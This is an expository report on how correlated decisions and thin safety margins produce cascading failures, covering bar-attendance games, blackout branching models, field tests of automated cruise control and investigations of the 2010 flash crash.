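Agents can also cause a failure when none of them is faulty, if too many want the same thing at once. In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur illustrated this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide whether to go, without consulting one another, and those who go enjoy it only if at most 60 turn up. Any forecast that everyone believes and acts on will be wrong. For example, if all 100 people expect the bar to be quiet, they all go and it is overcrowded.

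If each of 100 people tosses their own coin to decide whether to go to the bar, 50 go on average, and more than 60 go about 2 per cent of the time. If everyone follows a single coin toss, the average is still 50, but either nobody goes or all 100 do, so the bar is too full half the time. Each person's chance of going is the same in both cases. Mori and Johnson (2026) use the problem to test AI agents in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, and point out that identical random policies are safe if the draws are independent. The danger comes from agents that reason in similar, deterministic ways about the same history.

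Computer networks have long relied on this principle. When two devices on an old-style Ethernet cable transmit at the same moment, both follow the same rule and wait a random time before trying again. Because each draws its own waiting time, they are unlikely to collide repeatedly.

Independent draws do not help if shared information changes everybody's probability. Suppose all 100 people hear that the bar was half empty last week, and each becomes 70 per cent likely to go, up from 50 per cent. They still decide independently, but more than 60 of them go about 98 per cent of the time.

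Correlation also determines how much spare capacity a group needs. If people decide by independent coin flips, the standard deviation of attendance is 5 people, so a capacity of 60 is two standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.3 between people's decisions, the standard deviation is 28, and the same protection would require a capacity of 105, which is more than the size of the whole group. The same applies to a shared reserve, such as a team of human helpers for a fleet of vehicles, which saves money only if the vehicles rarely all need help at once.

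The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned Arthur's problem into the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few strategies, which are tables that give a choice for every possible sequence of recent results, and uses the one that would have done best so far. If the players remember two rounds, there are four sequences and therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. With a hundred or so players sharing these tables, large crowds use the same one, and attendance on each side swings more than it would if they tossed coins.

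With a memory of three rounds there are 256 tables, and the number rises steeply as memory gets longer. At intermediate memory lengths, roughly as many players use a given table as use its opposite. In crowd–anticrowd theory, these opposing players cancel in pairs, so if 30 players follow a table and 28 follow the opposite one, only two are left over. The swings can then be smaller than if every player tossed a coin, because the players' choices are negatively correlated. A varied group can therefore be safer than one whose members choose independently, at least when the varied group's members adapt to each other.

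People do not reliably achieve this. Mori and Johnson cite experiments by Chmura and Pitz in which human players produced oscillations and frequent extremes. Replacing people with identical deterministic agents may still make crowding worse, but human groups already do worse than an ideal crowd whose members choose by tossing coins.

### Cascades as family trees

When a failure overloads other units, the total depends on how many further failures each one causes. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, treat a blackout like a family tree. A power line that fails is a parent, and the failures it causes are its children. If each failure has λ children on average, one initial failure leads to an expected total of

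1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ),

as long as λ is below 1. The total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. If λ is above 1, the cascade may not stop until it has reached most of the system.

Most cascades are small even when the average is large. In a version of the model where the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events, 39 per cent of cascades at λ = 0.95 end with the initial failure, and more than half end after at most two failures. An operator could therefore see many small incidents without suspecting that the average cascade has 20 failures. When λ reaches 1, the chance that a cascade exceeds a given size falls only to about a third when that size is multiplied by ten.

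Many connections that each rarely spread a failure can add up to a high λ. In a system of 1,000 components, if each failure has a 0.1 per cent chance of disabling any particular other component, λ is about 1. An engineer who examined one pair at a time would find each connection very safe. Dobson, Carreras and Newman suggest that running a power grid over the internet could add many such connections, whereas traditional controls deliberately separate parts of the grid by distance, frequency and timing.

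### How spare capacity changes λ

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005), in *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure*, show how λ depends on the safety margin. Their model works in these steps:

1. Each of 1,000 components starts with a random load, spread evenly between a minimum and the limit at which it fails.
2. A disturbance adds 0.04 per cent of that limit to every load.
3. Any component over its limit fails, and each failure adds another 0.04 per cent to all the others.
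4. The third step repeats until no more components fail.

A failure pushes over the limit those components that had less than 0.04 per cent to spare. When the minimum load rises, the loads are squeezed into a narrower range, so more components are that close to the limit. With these numbers, λ equals 0.2 divided by the average spare capacity. Halving the spare capacity therefore doubles λ, with the following results:

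| Average load | Average spare capacity | λ | Chance that nothing fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 61% | Practically zero |
| 80% | 20% | 1 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 14% | 80% |

Raising the average load from 80 to 90 per cent gives an operator an eighth more output, but it also raises the chance that the same small disturbance will bring down the whole system from 0.3 to 80 per cent. Real systems are less uniform, but the model explains why a modest increase in output can abruptly reduce safety.

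Dobson and his co-authors propose that operators keep λ below a chosen maximum, and acknowledge that this limits how much power the grid carries. Operators would accept a certain, daily loss of capacity to avoid a rare blackout. Dobson and his co-authors also cite work suggesting that economic and social pressures push grids towards λ = 1. This resembles Rasmussen's account of how organisations drift towards the boundary of safe performance.

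Measurements from a real grid are more reassuring. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, analysed 10,942 automatic line outages over 14 years at a large North American utility. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came at least an hour after the previous one, and as the start of a new generation within the same cascade if it came more than a minute after. λ was 0.28, and 84 per cent of cascades ended with the first generation. At peak hours λ was 0.36, compared with 0.25 at other times. The theory predicts this if higher loads make failures spread, though a difference in weather could also contribute.

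Weather made a much larger difference. In cascades that involved bad weather, λ was 0.55, compared with 0.13 in the rest. But lines failed about seven times as often during storms as at other times, so several could fail within an hour without affecting one another. The method would still count the later failures as children of the earlier ones, because it can't distinguish a common cause from a cascade. The researchers warn that they cannot attribute most of the increase to spreading. Separating the two requires knowing why each line failed as well as when.

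Researchers also disagree about why very large failures are as common as they are. Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Tails in Dynamic Flow Networks*, object that the branching model assumes simple dynamics and allows only one rate at which cascades become rarer as their size increases. They instead attribute the uneven sizes of failures to uneven demand. A few cities are far larger than the rest, and the largest disruptions usually occur when one location has much greater demand than the others.

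Spare capacity helps under both explanations, but they differ on how much it protects against the worst events. In the branching model, enough spare capacity keeps λ well below 1 and makes very large cascades practically impossible. In the model by Janicka and colleagues, extra capacity generally makes all large failures rarer by the same proportion. If it halves the chance of losing 1,000 units, it also halves the chance of losing 10,000, but neither chance becomes negligible.

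### Tuning for the expected disturbance

Spare capacity can also be in the wrong place. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) describes systems that designers have tuned to perform well under the disturbances they expect. Its example is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square is empty or has a tree. A spark lands somewhere and burns the tree it hits, along with every tree connected to it. The owner wants as many trees as possible to survive.

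If the owner plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until they form one large connected cluster, and then it falls because a single spark can burn most of the forest. The owner can do much better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle's procedure added trees one at a time, always in the square that most improved the expected yield, and produced a forest in which more than 90 per cent of all squares still had a tree after the spark.

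The procedure concentrates firebreaks where sparks are common. Most fires are therefore small, but an occasional spark elsewhere burns a large stand. The design is also fragile in ways that a random forest is not. If one tree grows in a firebreak, fire can get through. If sparks begin to land evenly across the forest, the undivided stands burn more often, and large fires become more common than small ones.

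This design keeps fires of the expected kind much smaller than they are in the random forest. It is fragile only when the designer has made a mistake or conditions have changed. Carlson and Doyle suggest planting fewer trees than the maximum and using the space for more barriers. Cars that follow one another at the shortest gap a working radio link allows have a similar weakness, since they handle ordinary braking well but have no distance to spare when the link fails.

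Critics have mostly attacked the statistics. Carlson and Doyle presented their theory as an explanation for power laws, the pattern in which failures ten times as large are rarer by a constant factor. According to *Re-inventing Willis*, their generalised model has to assume other power laws to produce this one. The main rival theory, self-organised criticality, holds that systems drift to a critical point without any designer. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), the theories differ mainly in how they explain large, possibly catastrophic events.

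Neither criticism affects the claim about fragility, and Carlson and Doyle themselves called power laws the least important of the features they listed. A more serious limitation is that the forest model is only an illustration, and they warned that it was not a realistic model of any particular system. It shows that optimisation can create hidden fragility, but not how often this happens in real systems.

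### When a shared fault meets a thin margin

In the branching model, as in the earlier example of 100 machines, correlation bunches failures together without changing their average number. Correlation does change the average if every component has a minimum margin. Suppose again that each failure adds 0.04 per cent to the load of every other component, and all components keep at least 2 per cent of their capacity free. Up to 50 simultaneous failures are then harmless. But if a software fault disables 100 components together, each of the others receives an extra 4 per cent, and those with less than that to spare also fail, starting a cascade that independent failures would not have caused.

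Each combination calls for a different defence:

| | The failure does not spread | The failure spreads |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial failures are independent** | Lifts in different buildings break down on different days. Repairs and backups are enough. | A relative is late to collect one hospital patient, and the delay reaches the operating theatre. One spare bed would stop it. |
| **Initial failures are correlated** | Solids plug a shared pipe connection, and two pressure sensors stop working. Separate connections would help, but a third sensor on the same one would not. | Data centres in Virginia leave the grid after the same disturbance, and the voltage rise makes more of them leave. Both varied settings and a wider margin would help. |

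## Road tests of automated cars following one another

Human drivers can cause a jam in steady traffic without an accident or a narrowing road. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues asked the drivers of 22 cars to keep to 30 kilometres an hour on a circular track 230 metres long (news release *An accident?*, 2008). Small differences in speed grew until some cars stopped briefly. The jam then travelled backwards round the track at about the speed of a jam on a real motorway.

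In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a slightly longer circle. A wave appeared in each of three runs, after 55 to 161 seconds. The researchers had told the drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth out the waves on purpose. This removed slack that more relaxed drivers might have left, so the runs don't show how easily people create waves on an ordinary road.

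Stop-and-go waves are common on some roads. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) reports them every day in nine weeks of weekday-morning traffic, tracked in 2024 by 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Automated cars could therefore amplify disturbances and still be an improvement on human drivers.

### Inferring stability from a car's behaviour

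Carmakers keep the software of their adaptive cruise control secret, so researchers have to infer its stability from how the car drives. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues did this for seven 2018 models from two makes in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2021), using more than 1,200 miles of driving. Their method had four steps:

1. A lead car changed speed according to a script, for example by alternating between 55 and 49 miles an hour. The test car followed on cruise control, and satellite receivers recorded the position and speed of both.
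2. The researchers assumed that the test car's acceleration followed a formula with five unknown numbers. These were the strength of its reaction to an error in distance, the strength of its reaction to a difference in speed, the time gap, the distance at standstill, and the delay in sensing the car ahead.
3. A computer searched for the five numbers that best reproduced the recorded speeds.
4. The researchers calculated whether a line of cars obeying the fitted formula would amplify a disturbance.

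All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings. For slow disturbances, stability requires 2k_v h + k_p h² to be at least 2, but the published numbers give values of only about 0.3 to 0.9 for the 14 combinations of car and setting. The sensing delay makes the requirement stricter.

A longer gap helped less than it could have, because every car also reacted more weakly to speed differences at its longest setting. In one model the time gap rose from 0.8 to 2.1 seconds, but it reacted half as strongly to those differences.

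These findings depend on the fitted formula, and other parameter values might fit the data almost as well. Stern, Gunter and Work, in *Modeling and assessing adaptive cruise control stability*, checked this for a 2015 electric saloon by forcing the formula to be string stable and measuring how much worse it fitted. The error rose by 26 per cent at the shortest gap setting and 7 per cent at the longest, so the evidence of instability is stronger for short gaps than for long ones.

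### Lines of production cars

Gunter and colleagues also tested one of their predictions directly. Seven cars of the same model, all at the shortest gap setting, followed a lead car at 50 miles an hour. When the lead car slowed by 6 miles an hour, each car behind it slowed more than the one ahead. The last slowed by 25 miles an hour, which took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the system disengaged and the driver had to take over.

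The slowdown grew from 6 to 25 miles an hour over seven cars, or about 23 per cent per car. The fitted formula had predicted a slowdown of only 21 miles an hour for the last car, so it underestimated the instability. All the cars had the same minimum speed, so in a longer line the cars behind would probably have reached it too. Their drivers would then have had to take over one after another in the middle of a sharp slowdown.

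In simulations, one model could not form a line of more than four cars without a collision or a disengagement, while a hybrid managed 15. Gunter and colleagues caution that real cars have emergency braking, which the simulations left out.

Lines that mixed different models were also unstable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Car-following behavior characteristics of adaptive cruise control vehicles based on empirical experiments*, describe a European Commission test in which a line of five different models was unstable in every trial. They also describe a 500-kilometre trip on Dutch public roads with seven cars from four makers, in which the line became unstable once it was longer than three or four cars. Both results fit the theory that this kind of amplification does not depend on shared software.

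An unstable car still damps some disturbances. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that the 2015 electric saloon at its shortest gap setting amplified only disturbances that repeated less often than about once every 18 seconds. At the longest setting, the threshold was about 53 seconds.

In a simulated line of cars at the longest setting, a sudden slowdown shrank at first because its quick part died out, and it was still small after 15 cars. But its slow part kept growing, and in lines of more than about 30 cars the whole disturbance began to grow again. A road test with eight cars would therefore have suggested that this system smooths traffic.

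None of these experiments compared the cars with human drivers in the same conditions. Gunter and colleagues say that commercial cruise control may still amplify disturbances less than people do. The cars in their tests and in Li and colleagues' tests date from 2015 to 2019, so the results may not hold for cars on sale in 2026.

### Did the makers trade stability for capacity?

Drivers can usually choose among several gap settings, so researchers can measure the effect of a longer gap. Shi and Li tested all four settings on two Lincoln saloons, built in 2016 and 2017, driving in a line behind a third car. At the shortest setting, the last car's speed varied on average 47 per cent more than the lead car's. At the longest setting, it still varied 18 per cent more.

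Shi and Li calculated that cars reacting this gently would need gaps of 4 to 5 seconds to be string stable. The actual gaps were 1 to 2.4 seconds. At 88 kilometres an hour, one lane can carry about 2,950 cars an hour at the shortest setting and about 770 at the stable gap, which would leave 110 metres of empty road in front of each car.

If automated cars left longer gaps, other drivers would probably move into them. Li and colleagues left out their test car's longest gap setting because drivers cut in so often that the team could hardly complete a trial. This supports Shi and Li's suggestion that manufacturers choose short gaps to please customers.

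Automation had not reduced the distance that human drivers keep. Li and colleagues review studies of everyday driving in which average time gaps were longer with cruise control than without it. The cars were unstable largely because they were slow to respond. Li and colleagues found a response time comparable to a human driver's, and the five cars in the European test took between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds to respond. Cars that respond as slowly as people save no reaction time that could be used to increase road capacity or safety.

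Makers could also have improved stability with quicker sensing or a stronger reaction, though a stronger reaction can make the ride less comfortable. The margin in these cars was small relative to their delays. The makers gave up stability for shorter gaps, but the gaps were no shorter than those left by the human drivers the cars replaced.

### One car that damps the waves

An automated car can also smooth the traffic around it. In the ring experiments by Stern and colleagues, one specially equipped car drove at close to the average speed of the traffic. When the car ahead sped up, a gap opened, and when it slowed again, the gap absorbed the slowdown. The equipped car hardly braked, so it passed little of the slowdown on to the cars behind.

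The researchers tried three ways of controlling this car, and compared traffic with a wave against the best period under control:

| Control of the one car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a target speed set by the researchers | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| Trained human with a target speed set by an observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
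| Program that estimated the target speed itself | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

The trained human also damped the wave, so the technique does not depend on automation. It needs a driver who leaves room for the next slowdown, much as one empty bed would have ended the delays in the full hospital. A program may do this more consistently than a person. The third program needed no observer because it used the car's own average speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap.

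The effect depended on choosing the right speed. In the first run, traffic was smoothest when the target was 7.5 metres per second. At 8 metres per second the car was faster than the traffic, so it kept catching up and having to slow down, and a wave formed again.

The gain in flow is less certain than the reduction in braking. In the first run, flow was highest, at 2,133 cars an hour, after the researchers had switched off the program and the wave was returning. The drivers may simply have gone faster as the run continued, so the program may not have caused all of the 14.1 per cent increase.

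The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and companies, tested this approach on a real motorway. The trial ran on Interstate 24 from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. It used 100 cars, all Nissan Rogues, Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s. INFORMS (2023) reports that various control programs overrode the cars' factory cruise control. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes the trial as the largest experiment of its kind to date.

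*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) analyses the effect of a single car from this fleet during the morning rush hour of 16 November, on 9.3 kilometres of a road that carries over 150,000 vehicles a day. The car reduced variation in speed, both over time and between vehicles. This is evidence that the ring result can carry over to dense, multi-lane traffic, but it comes from one car in one hour, and traffic varies a good deal on its own.

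Vanderbilt University's announcement also said that one such car could influence up to 20 others, but the consortium had not yet analysed its data. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the project aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10 per cent more energy-efficient, a modest target compared with the ring results. The project used models to estimate fuel use from speed, acceleration and the slope of the road, whereas devices in the cars on the ring had recorded fuel use directly.

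### Cooperative cruise control in ordinary traffic

Cars that exchange radio messages can follow closely without amplifying disturbances, as long as other drivers don't cut in between them. Calvert and van Arem (2020), in *Cooperative adaptive cruise control and intelligent traffic signal interaction*, tested this with seven Toyota Priuses on a 12-kilometre suburban road near Amsterdam. The organisers kept the trial secret so that other drivers would behave normally.

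With radio, the cars kept a gap of 0.6 seconds of travel plus 5 metres, or 22 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. Without radio, they kept 0.8 seconds plus 5 metres. The test required the extra 5 metres. In steady traffic, the typical gap with radio was clearly shorter than when the same test drivers drove by hand, so automation reduced the safety margin here. However, the radio-linked cars kept steadier gaps than the human drivers, and the trial had no accidents.

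The lines kept breaking up, mostly because other cars cut in. Cars in a line of three spent 76 per cent of the time following by radio, for an average of 122 seconds before an interruption. In a line of seven, these figures fell to 52 per cent and 49 seconds. Most cut-ins happened near junctions, where drivers were changing lanes to turn off or merging after a lane ended. The lines could often re-form later, for example when the cars caught up with one another at a red light.

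When a car cut in, the Prius behind it switched to ordinary cruise control, while the cars on either side of the break could continue as two shorter lines. In one run, a single Prius switched to ordinary cruise control and its speed began to oscillate. The whole line then switched as a safety measure, and the speed swings grew for more than a minute before the cars returned to radio mode.

This was a small cascade, and the mode the cars fell back to was less stable, as the theory of lost radio links predicts. The test drivers disliked using ordinary cruise control while driving in a line and sometimes switched it off because they felt unsafe. Calvert and van Arem could not tell whether the shorter gaps improved traffic flow, because seven cars were too few to affect it.

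### From a few cars to a full motorway

Slow amplification is hard to detect in a short line of cars. At its longest gap setting, the 2015 electric saloon had a peak gain of about 1.045, for disturbances that repeat about every 100 seconds. Such a disturbance grows by a little over a third across seven cars, and a researcher could mistake that growth for ordinary variation. Across 50 cars it grows about ninefold, unless the cars reach the limits of their brakes or cruise control first.

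Tests on quiet roads also leave out the most common interruption, another car cutting in. Shi and Li ran their tests when traffic was light, and Li and colleagues discarded a trial whenever another car cut in. This makes the measurements cleaner, but the Dutch trial suggests that a long line in busy suburban traffic would rarely last a minute without an interruption. Each cut-in suddenly shortens a gap and starts a new disturbance, possibly before the last one has died out.

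The ring had only one lane, so nobody could cut in front of the car that was damping the waves. Stern and colleagues warned that large gaps may encourage lane changes on a wider road, and they programmed their car to close any gap that became too long. If many cars on a motorway left such gaps, drivers would have more places to cut in, but each car would also have to absorb less of a wave. The tests with one controlled car on a ring and with a line of eight cannot show which effect would be larger.

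## Investigations of flash crashes in automated markets

Thousands of automated systems have traded together in financial markets for years, and exchanges record orders to the millisecond. Road tests involve too few cars to show how automated systems behave together at that scale. In a flash crash, prices plunge and then largely recover, usually within minutes and without news that could explain the fall. The American crash of 6 May 2010 is the most closely studied, but researchers still disagree about its cause.

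### Spare capacity in a market

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, called resting orders. Suppose traders have offered to buy 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.90 and 100 at $9.80. Selling 100 shares brings in $10.00 for each, but selling 300 uses up all three offers and pushes the price down to $9.80. A market with many resting orders close to the current price has high liquidity, so people can sell a lot without moving the price much.

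Many resting orders come from market makers, who trade with people in a hurry to buy or sell. They hold what they have bought, their inventory, until a buyer turns up. If selling continues after they hold as much as they are willing to, they stop buying or offer much less.

The safety margin in a market is the stock of resting orders plus the inventory that market makers will still take on. Traders can withdraw this margin, and a computer can cancel an order in milliseconds, so an order book that looked full in calm trading may be nearly empty when a large seller arrives.

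Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, measured this margin in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded over the three days before the crash. The 16 most active intermediaries, which they call High Frequency Traders, accounted for about a third of all trading. Together these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500, while on 6 May, the day of the crash, one seller wanted to sell 75,000.

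Nobody in the E-mini market had a formal duty to keep buying. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theory by Huang and Wang that market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a large, temporary wave of selling because it is costly to be present in a market all the time. That cost would keep their safety margin thin whether people or computers did the trading.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Staff at two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in a joint report that autumn. Prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, resting buy orders in the E-mini had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

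At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling its 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The company had set its program to target a selling rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

Fast traders were among the first buyers and accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell about 3 per cent. Because few other buyers remained, the fast traders then traded with one another, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

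At 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. Fast traders alone were trading nearly 2,000 contracts a second, so these orders were enough for only about half a second of trading at that rate. The exchange's computers then automatically paused trading for five seconds. When it resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes during the recovery, at more than twice its earlier average rate. Prices rose despite the faster selling because buyers had returned, so the size of the sale cannot explain the crash by itself.

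### How the program removed time

Fast traders raised the trading volume by reselling contracts, and the program sold more as volume rose. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its target for the next minute was 900. If intermediaries passed contracts among themselves until the volume reached 20,000, the target rose to 1,800, although no new long-term buyer had arrived.

The strength of this loop is λ, the average number of further events that each event causes. If each contract the program sold led to five trades, the program would sell 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 more contracts, so λ would be 0.45. The selling would sustain itself only if λ reached 1, which would require about 11 trades per contract. The loop could therefore speed up the sale considerably without causing a runaway collapse on its own.

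The same company had previously taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts. Staff had entered some orders by hand and used programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because the market was already under stress that day, but the earlier method had left much more time for new buyers to arrive and for staff to stop the sale.

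Automation used up that time, but it is less clear that automation caused the thin order book earlier in the afternoon, since anxious human investors also withdraw when prices have been falling all day. Automated traders did make the remaining orders disappear faster than any person could have responded.

### From futures to individual shares

While the futures were recovering, many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after unusually sharp price moves, in case the data were wrong. This precaution was sensible, but the same price move triggered it at many firms at about the same time. Staff then had to decide whether it was safe to restart the systems. Some firms returned with much lower offers and others left the market.

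Ordinary investors' stop-loss orders made matters worse. These are instructions to a broker to sell if the price drops to a set level, so one fall can trigger sales that cause another. Some of these orders reached order books that contained only placeholder bids, such as one cent a share. Market makers had entered these bids to meet a duty to quote a price and had never expected anyone to accept them.

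Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which numbered nearly 21,000 according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to bear the loss, because a 50 per cent drop did not meet the 60 per cent threshold for cancellation.

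The large number of trading venues contributed to these extreme prices, because a sell order sent to one venue may find no buyers even if there are some on another. In *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012), Ananth Madhavan measured how widely trading in each security was spread across venues and found that this helps explain which securities had the most extreme moves.

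### Did fast traders cause it?

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether fast traders changed their behaviour during the crash. For every second of trading, they compared the change in these traders' inventories with the change in price, both over the three previous days and during the crash. The statistical relationship stayed the same for fast traders but changed for slower market makers.

On ordinary days, however, the fast traders tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, whereas a traditional market maker buys when prices fall. A trader who can accept an outdated offer before its owner cancels it can do this. The fast traders also kept their inventories small. As prices were falling sharply, they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, while slower market makers kept theirs until after the pause.

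These results fit the view that fast traders did not start the crash but made it worse. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim causation from the inventory data, because prices and inventories affect each other. The results weigh against a shared malfunction. Fast traders seem to have followed their usual rules, which did little harm as long as others were willing to hold what they sold.

Aldrich and colleagues examined all the orders at the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini book, including orders that never led to a trade. They compared the crash with 9 August 2011, the exchange's busiest day for electronic messages. Prices on the two days followed similar paths during the same hour of the afternoon, except for the sudden plunge and rebound in the crash. Heavy message traffic alone was therefore not enough to cause a crash.

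Aldrich and colleagues agree with the regulators that an unsettled market and a badly executed large sale are enough to explain the fall. In their simulation, the probability of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up resting orders to slower traders who care what the shares are worth. Once the slower traders leave, prices can move a long way regardless of value. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that other models could fit the data.

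In 2015 American authorities blamed the 2010 flash crash partly on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before they can be filled, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but his plea does not establish that he caused the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues think it very unlikely that he did. Sell orders had built up far from the current price in the hour before the crash, as the accusation implied, but the researchers found that such orders had almost no effect on later prices. They could not rule out that some programs had looked for and reacted to these orders, because nobody outside the trading firms could inspect the programs.

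### Why did the buyers leave?

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen attribute the shortage of buyers to a break in the links between markets. SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 and trades on stock exchanges, is a close substitute for the E-mini. If one becomes cheaper than the other, traders called arbitrageurs buy it and sell the other. E-mini sellers can therefore reach buyers in the share market indirectly, unless the arbitrageurs stop trading.

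Before the crash, prices for the same shares began to differ between venues, and the shares with the earliest breakdowns were the first to fall. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen compares the breakdown to the mild tremors that precede an earthquake. When the gap between E-minis and SPY was widest, traders were offering E-minis for over 1 per cent less than others would pay for SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the value of the sale.

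In this account, arbitrageurs coupled the futures and share markets by carrying the selling from the first into the second, which spread the fall but also brought in more buyers to absorb it. Kirilenko and colleagues found a gap of about 30,000 contracts between long-term sellers and long-term buyers in the minutes before the crash. A group of traders that probably included many arbitrageurs took on most of those contracts, far more than the fast traders and market makers could have held.

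Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" in *The Flash Crash* (2019). Arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices were already moving too quickly to trade safely. If so, the broken links were an early effect of the stress, and perhaps a useful warning, but not its original cause.

Faulty information is another possible cause. Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of SPY trades became increasingly delayed, starting at almost the same time as the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label these trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices, and returned once the labels had removed the confusion. The researchers describe this explanation as preliminary, since the rapid trading could also have caused the delay.

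Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, argue that market makers left the market because the order flow had become toxic. They define toxic orders in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012) as those that leave market makers trading at a loss, perhaps without knowing it. This happens when the people selling to market makers know more than they do about where the price is going. If market makers then leave, the next large order moves the price more.

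Their measure of toxicity, called VPIN, is based on how one-sided the trading is. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume, estimates how much of each block came from buyers and how much from sellers, and averages the difference over recent blocks:

VPIN = average of |buying volume − selling volume| ÷ total volume.

Easley and colleagues measured the imbalance in a block of trades as the difference between the number of contracts started by buyers and the number started by sellers, divided by the total. A block of 1,000 contracts with 600 started by buyers and 400 by sellers has a value of 0.2. If sellers start 900 and buyers 100, the value is 0.8. They found that the measure rose in the hours and days before the crash, and proposed a contract based on it so that market makers could protect themselves and stay in the market.

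Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that VPIN is a poor predictor of short-term volatility and that it reached its record high after the crash, not before. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they argued that VPIN is constructed in a way that guarantees it correlates with trading volume and volatility. When they controlled for the current level of both, VPIN did not improve predictions. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that they did not advocate the method Andersen and Bondarenko had criticized.

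The critics' result makes VPIN hard to rely on as an alarm, because a warning is useful only if it adds to what traders can already see on their screens. It does not disprove the simpler claim that market makers withdraw when they are losing money. The best-supported explanation of the crash is a large sale into a shrinking order book. The book may have shrunk because of broken arbitrage, late data or one-sided trading.

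### Shared rules at human speed

Markets can crash in a similar way without millisecond trading. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more index futures as share prices fell. A fund could limit its losses this way only if others were willing to buy while it sold, and that day many funds needed buyers at the same time.

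Sales by funds using portfolio insurance lowered prices further, which triggered more selling by the same funds, much as each failure causes others in the branching model of blackouts. A presidential commission put much of the blame on portfolio insurance and selling by other institutions.

The CFTC (1988) doubted this "cascade theory" after studying the timed trades of large brokers and their clients. It concluded that the theory could explain at most a limited, short-term adjustment between futures and share prices, and that this adjustment resulted from a general fall in what investors thought shares were worth. Share prices also fell sharply that month in many countries where portfolio insurance was rare. The shared rule probably added to the selling, but it is doubtful that it caused most of the fall.

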